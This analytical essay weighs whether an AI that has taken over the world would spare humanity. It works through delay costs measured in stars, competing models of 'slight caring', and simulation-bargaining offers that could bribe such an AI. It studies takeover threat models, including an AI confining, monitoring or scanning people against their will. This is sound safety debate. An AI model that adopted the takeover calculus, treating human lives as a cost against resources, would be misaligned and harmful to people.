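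People would lose a lot under this arrangement unless the AI did the work of the computers it took, since hospitals, power grids and food distribution all rely on them. Shulman's guards could run these services while keeping watch, which is partly why he thinks the AI could let people live well without giving them dangerous equipment. He said the AI would also give up little by not confining people to the Solar System or to primitive technology. Soares thinks it unlikely that humanity would survive at all in such a restricted state.

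The AI's need for security might also affect how it chose to spare people. On an intact Earth, it would have to watch every mine, laboratory and factory that people still controlled. If it moved people into shelters, it would build and run all the machinery itself, so they would have much less to make a rival from. If it ran people's minds as software on its own computers, it could monitor everything they did. Even if guarding Earth took almost no energy, the remaining risk could give the AI a reason to prefer shelters or brain scans to leaving Earth alone.

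## How large a motive the cost demands

If the AI can make the risk from a human-built rival small enough, its main loss from sparing humanity is again delay. Whether people live then depends on how long the AI would wait for their sake. Greenblatt and his critics disagree about how long that is, even when they agree on how much the AI would lose by waiting, because they mean different things by "caring slightly".

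### A billionth or a galaxy

In the discussion of Redwood Research's essay on takeover deaths, one critic called it a fallacy to infer that an AI that cares slightly about humans would give them a small share of its resources. Suppose that if the AI saves Earth, it loses one galaxy it could have settled later. That galaxy may be only a billionth of those within reach, but it contains a hundred billion stars, and an AI that likes humans only slightly would rather have those stars than save Earth.

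The critic compares this with buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Even a shopper who wants some variety might buy only their five favourite fruits, which would exclude apples if they rank tenth.

Greenblatt replied that he would call this a slight preference. He agreed that an AI might prefer Earth to survive and still find the galaxies more attractive. He uses slight caring to mean that the AI would give up a fixed share of its resources, even after learning that it was extremely rich.

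Both kinds of caring can be written as short formulas. A delay of *t* years loses the AI a share *t*/*T* of everything within reach, where *T* is 5.5 billion years. If the AI could obtain *R* in all, it loses *Rt*/*T*. An AI with linear returns that would give up a fixed amount *w* for human survival therefore waits only if

*t* < *wT*/*R*

An AI that would give up a fixed share *f* of whatever it could obtain waits if

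*t* < *fT*

| What the AI would give up for human survival | Longest delay it would accept |
|---|---|
| One star | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| One galaxy | Nearly four months |
| A trillionth of everything | Two days |
| A ten-billionth of everything | Six and a half months |
| A billionth of everything | Five and a half years |

A fixed motive worth a galaxy would be strong enough for the AI to accept shelters that delayed it by a month or two, but not an intact Earth that delayed it by one to three years. A fixed motive worth a single star would not be strong enough for either.

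However, an AI that cares about people in proportion to its wealth can be worse for them than one that values them at a fixed amount. If alien civilisations limit the AI to a million galaxies, it loses only one galaxy for every 330 years of delay. An AI that valued humanity at one galaxy would wait for centuries, while one that would give up a billionth of its resources would wait only four months.

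### Would a superintelligence care in proportion to its wealth?

Diminishing returns could produce the kind of caring Greenblatt describes. Suppose the AI's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its resources *R*, so each doubling adds the same amount, and that it gets a fixed bonus *v* if people survive. Giving up resources *C* lowers its satisfaction by ln(*R*/(*R* − *C*)), which is about *C*/*R* when *C* is small relative to *R*. The AI spares people if *v* is greater than *C*/*R*, so it behaves as if it had set aside a fixed share *v* of its resources for them.

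The critic thinks Greenblatt has to assume either something like this or that the AI has a strong taste for variety. On that view, an AI that cares slightly about people won't protect them unless its mind has some extra feature.

Greenblatt denies that he is assuming diminishing returns, and points to people's unwillingness to kill everyone on Earth for a galaxy. But that unwillingness doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of caring, because someone who valued humanity at exactly two galaxies would also refuse, and so would someone with a simple rule against killing.

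Better evidence would be that people give more as they get richer. Americans have given roughly 2% of national income to charity since the 1970s, while average income has more than doubled, which suggests that people care in proportion to their wealth. But a commenter on Matolcsi's simulation proposal argued that money has diminishing returns today partly because people use up their best opportunities to spend it. Future beings who used resources directly for their final goals might not run out of opportunities, and giving up even one part in a hundred million would then be a much greater sacrifice.

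Another of Greenblatt's critics called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to care in this way. The critic thought a mind so insensitive to large numbers would lose many of its general abilities. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because someone who gives away a tenth of their income still gains by earning more and has good reason to invest carefully. An AI could likewise count galaxies accurately while acquiring them and set aside a fixed share at the end.

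The number of other things the AI cares about is a more serious problem. One commenter suggested that it might want to give a tiny share to humanity and to each of a vast number of other things. No more than a billion aims can each receive a billionth of its resources. If humans ranked equally with a trillion other things, they could get at most a trillionth, which is enough for two days. The AI might also not divide its resources into shares. It could instead choose the best use for each block of resources in turn, and giving a block to humans might never be the best use.

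An AI that cared about more than humans could also find them harder to spare. Another commenter imagined an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as about people. Protecting those animals would mean preserving whole ecosystems, so shelters for humans wouldn't be enough.

Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic after further thought. He gave about a 35% chance that an AI's own values would lead it to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide a motive that large, assuming AIs care about trade with distant or hypothetical partners and nobody offers more for a different outcome. A motive of exactly that size would be enough to justify six and a half months of delay.

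If the two chances were independent and the conditions for trade held, the probability that at least one motive exists would be about 84%. The true figure should be lower because, as Greenblatt agreed, both estimates depend partly on how natural it is for powerful minds to be kind. If one estimate is too high, the other probably is too.

### Eight billion deaths against a delay

A reader of Redwood Research's blog offered a set of values under which an AI might spare people. The AI loses one unit of value for each human it kills, gains 10 for each star it lets humans have, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. It would therefore lose eight billion units by killing everyone. The reader concluded that the AI would slow its industry to avoid killing people, but would give them nothing beyond what they needed to live and perhaps be happy.

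Suppose an AI values the eight billion people on Earth as much as eight million stars. That is far more than the Solar System is worth to it, but far less than the reachable universe. On the lowest estimate of the number of stars, each second of delay loses the AI about 5,800 of them, so it would wait up to 23 minutes to save everyone on Earth. On the highest estimate, it would wait up to 14 seconds.

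The same calculation shows how much the AI would have to value each person.

| Delay | Stars lost per person alive today |
|---|---|
| One month | 2 to 200 |
| One year | 23 to 2,300 |
| Three years | 70 to 7,000 |

In the reader's example, the AI values a life at a thousandth of a star. To justify a month's delay, even on the lowest estimate, it would have to value a life about two thousand times as much, or at about two stars. That much concern is hard to call slight in an AI that has plans for every star. It isn't absurd, though, and many people would say that no number of lifeless stars is worth one human life.

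Another commenter made a similar comparison using computation, estimating that a kilogram of matter could support at least 10³⁵ operations per second. If a person needs 100 times their own weight in supporting material, keeping them alive for one second means forgoing 10³⁹ operations, about what all of today's computers could do in three billion years. The commenter concluded that an AI would never keep people in biological form.

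That number is enormous in absolute terms but tiny as a share of the AI's resources. Eight tonnes for each of eight billion people is 64 billion tonnes, about one part in five billion of Mercury's mass. The comparison would persuade an AI that placed a small fixed value on people, but for an AI that set aside a share of its resources, the loss would be negligible.

### What ten planets would buy

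If sparing Earth means giving up only one planet, Matolcsi's offer of ten planets is enough for an AI that puts the chance that it is being tested in a simulation above one in eleven. If the AI also has to delay its expansion, ten planets may not be enough.

Let *p* be the chance that the AI is in a test, *G* the reward for sparing people and *C* what it loses if the world is real. An AI with linear returns accepts if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

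*p* > *C*/(*C* + *G*)

A month's delay loses at least 15 billion stars. Even if the AI valued each of the ten planets as highly as a whole star, the delay would be worthwhile only if the chance that its world was real were no more than one in 1.5 billion. If it thought a test and a real world equally likely, the reward would have to be worth more than 15 billion stars. If it put the chance of a test at one in eleven, the reward would have to be worth more than 150 billion.

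Matolcsi addresses this problem in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He calls ten a made-up number and uses Ord's figure of one part in five billion lost for each year of delay, allowing for a higher loss if aliens are expanding towards Earth. He proposes finding out how much the simulated AI expects to lose by waiting and promising it significantly more. He thinks enough people would contribute that a successful civilisation could devote one part in ten million of its resources to keeping such promises.

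The table compares the two offers using the lowest estimate of the number of stars. It assumes that the successful civilisation controls as much as the AI could obtain and that the AI would receive the whole payment.

| Delay | Chance of a test needed if the reward is ten planets | Chance needed if the reward is a ten-millionth of a universe |
|---|---|---|
| One month | All but 1 in 1.5 billion | 1 in 6,600 |
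| One year | All but 1 in 18 billion | 1 in 550 |
| Three years | All but 1 in 55 billion | 1 in 180 |

The larger offer is enough to change the decision of an AI that thinks such a test is fairly unlikely, and it also looks feasible. If the universe were divided equally among everyone alive today, as Matolcsi imagines, an eighth of one person's share would compensate the AI for a month's delay at even odds.

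A year's delay would lose the AI more if aliens were also expanding. Matolcsi argues that such aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, and estimates that the delay would then lose at most one part in 100 million. That estimate is based on lost distance, and the share of volume lost is about three times as large. At that loss, the AI would accept a ten-millionth of a universe in return for a year's delay only if it put the chance that it was being tested at 23% or more.

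Matolcsi also doubts that the AI would mind the delay much. It might need time to make sure that its probes and successors shared its goals before it sent them beyond its control. If these checks took ten years and its industry would otherwise be ready in seven, it could spend three years protecting Earth without launching any later. This is a good reply if checking is the slowest part, but if industry is slower, any extra time spent protecting people still delays the launch.

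The deal itself could add a delay. Matolcsi wants the AI to rewrite itself so that it will never harm humans, and to do this before it becomes much smarter or better informed. He would let it take as long as it needs. He expects the AI to lose little by this, because it would want to learn how to control its successors anyway.

Soares thinks the number of simulations is irrelevant to an AI that cares about the world outside its own experience, and he proposed a test without simulations. On one interpretation of quantum physics, every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch of reality, so humans who kept control of AI in some branches could reward AIs in others for sparing people. If humans survive in one branch out of *X* and offer 1/*Y* of their universe, the AI gains from the deal only if 1/(*XY*) of a universe is more than it loses by sparing people.

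For a month's delay, *XY* must be less than 66 billion. If humans survive in only one branch in a billion, they would have to offer about 1.5% of their universe to cover a month's delay, or 18% to cover a year's. Soares suspects the odds are far worse. If survival required 75 coin tosses to land the right way, the odds would be 1 in 2⁷⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². The reachable universe has 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, so the survivors would struggle to buy back even one star with everything they owned.

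Matolcsi found such long odds implausible because ordinary accidents, such as a war that halted chip production, could change how AI development turned out. Greenblatt also argued that help need not come from humans. If species that evolved naturally control 1% of reality and use a millionth of that share to rescue others, they could offer a hundred-millionth of a universe, enough for about 55 years of delay.

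That would be ample, but there is no evidence for either number, and the rescuers would have to care about strangers. Soares expects them to favour civilisations more like their own. Others might also offer the AI more to do something else. The AI also has to make its largest sacrifice early, when it may not yet be able to predict what distant beings would offer. One commenter suggested that it could spare people at first and kill them later if no deal materialised, but by then it would already have suffered most of the loss from sparing them.

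### Aims too small to act on

Even an AI that would gain by sparing people might never get round to it, just as people neglect most of their minor aims.

People neglect their weakest aims partly because they can't divide their attention finely enough. A billionth of the time a person spends awake in a year is a fiftieth of a second, which is too short to recall the aim. An AI could divide its attention much further. By the time its waste heat equalled 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth, it would have enough power to run 87 trillion minds as efficient as a human brain. A trillionth of that would be 87 minds working full time on keeping people alive.

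Those minds would also need materials and machines, and the AI would have to let them borrow against its future wealth. At the same stage, a billionth of its power would be 1.7 megawatts, enough to support about 140 people in shelters with food grown under lamps. An AI that gave each aim a fixed share of its current output would let nearly everyone die, even though the same share of its eventual wealth could have saved them all. Greenblatt's estimate therefore holds only if the AI counts everything it will ever own and is willing to spend humanity's share in advance.

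The critic who made the fruit comparison raised a related doubt about long plans, using the example of an AI model that replaces galaxies with things it likes and usually, but not always, picks its favourite option. It would sometimes save Earth if that took a single move, but a plan with many moves would give it many chances to change its mind. If it chose Earth 1% of the time and had to do so ten times in a row, it would succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts.

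This worry is reasonable for an AI that keeps reconsidering its aims. It wouldn't apply to an AI that decided once and gave the job to a few dedicated minds, unless that AI later took back their resources.

### Keeping humans or replacing them

An AI that acts on slight preferences may also have some that are bad for people. The same critic suggested that it might want to remake Earth to grow the economy, maximise obedience to the law, or create plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. If slight preferences can determine what the AI does, there is no obvious reason why the one that favours existing humans should outweigh the others.

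Greenblatt answered that the AI could keep people alive without giving up much, while doing something else with the planet. He also thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill or drastically alter the people now living. In Redwood Research's essay, he gives about an 8% chance that such motives cause a large number of deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction. He suspects most AIs would, on reflection, want something less specific than a particular fate for today's humans.

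That might not help people much, because a less specific wish could be easier to satisfy without them. The reader who proposed the unit values guessed that if an AI took over with some concern for humans left over from training, 99% of the time it would create crude simulated people who praised its work around the clock, though the reader admitted making up the number. Another commenter compared this with giving a plush toy to someone who wants a pet. But many people who want a pet wouldn't accept a toy, and an AI might not accept imitation people either.

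Replacement is tempting for an AI because it can wait. The AI could store human genetic records, send out its probes at full speed, and grow new humans on a spare planet centuries later. It would avoid nearly all the delay. It would therefore keep the people now alive only if

*w*₁ − *w*₂ > *C*₁ − *C*₂

where *w*₁ and *C*₁ are what it would give up for existing people and what saving them would take, and *w*₂ and *C*₂ are the same amounts for their replacements. Suppose the AI would give up a billionth of its resources for existing people and 99% as much for new ones. The difference is only a hundred-billionth, which pays for about 20 days of delay. The AI might build shelters if they delayed it by no more than that, but it wouldn't leave Earth intact. If it liked the replacements just as much, it wouldn't wait at all.

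An AI that wanted the human species to continue, but didn't care about each person, could also save just a small group. If sheltering eight billion people delayed it by 16 days, and the delay were proportional to the number of people sheltered, sheltering 10,000 would delay it by less than two seconds.

Respect for what existing people want would protect them better, since neither imitations nor descendants could take their place. Greenblatt thinks AIs have a reasonable chance of developing a little of this respect without any special effort by their makers. He compared this to humans meeting aliens who only wanted to keep living on their own planet, and asked whether the humans would do something as bad as killing them.

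A critic replied by imagining a different planet, whose inhabitants want to build a superintelligence that will turn them and their children into paperclips. The critic predicted that many humans would demand to stop them by force, over their strong objections. That seems likely, and most people would probably approve of using force. An AI might similarly scan people against their will and believe it was being kind, because it was confident that they would be grateful after a month's reflection.

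A buyer could try to prevent this by stating exactly what it wants in return. Matolcsi would give the AI ten planets if it left people alone, minus something for each person it killed, but only two if it killed everyone physically and ran their minds as software. The extra eight planets are far too few, because if keeping people physically alive took the AI just one day longer than scanning them, it would lose at least 500 million stars.
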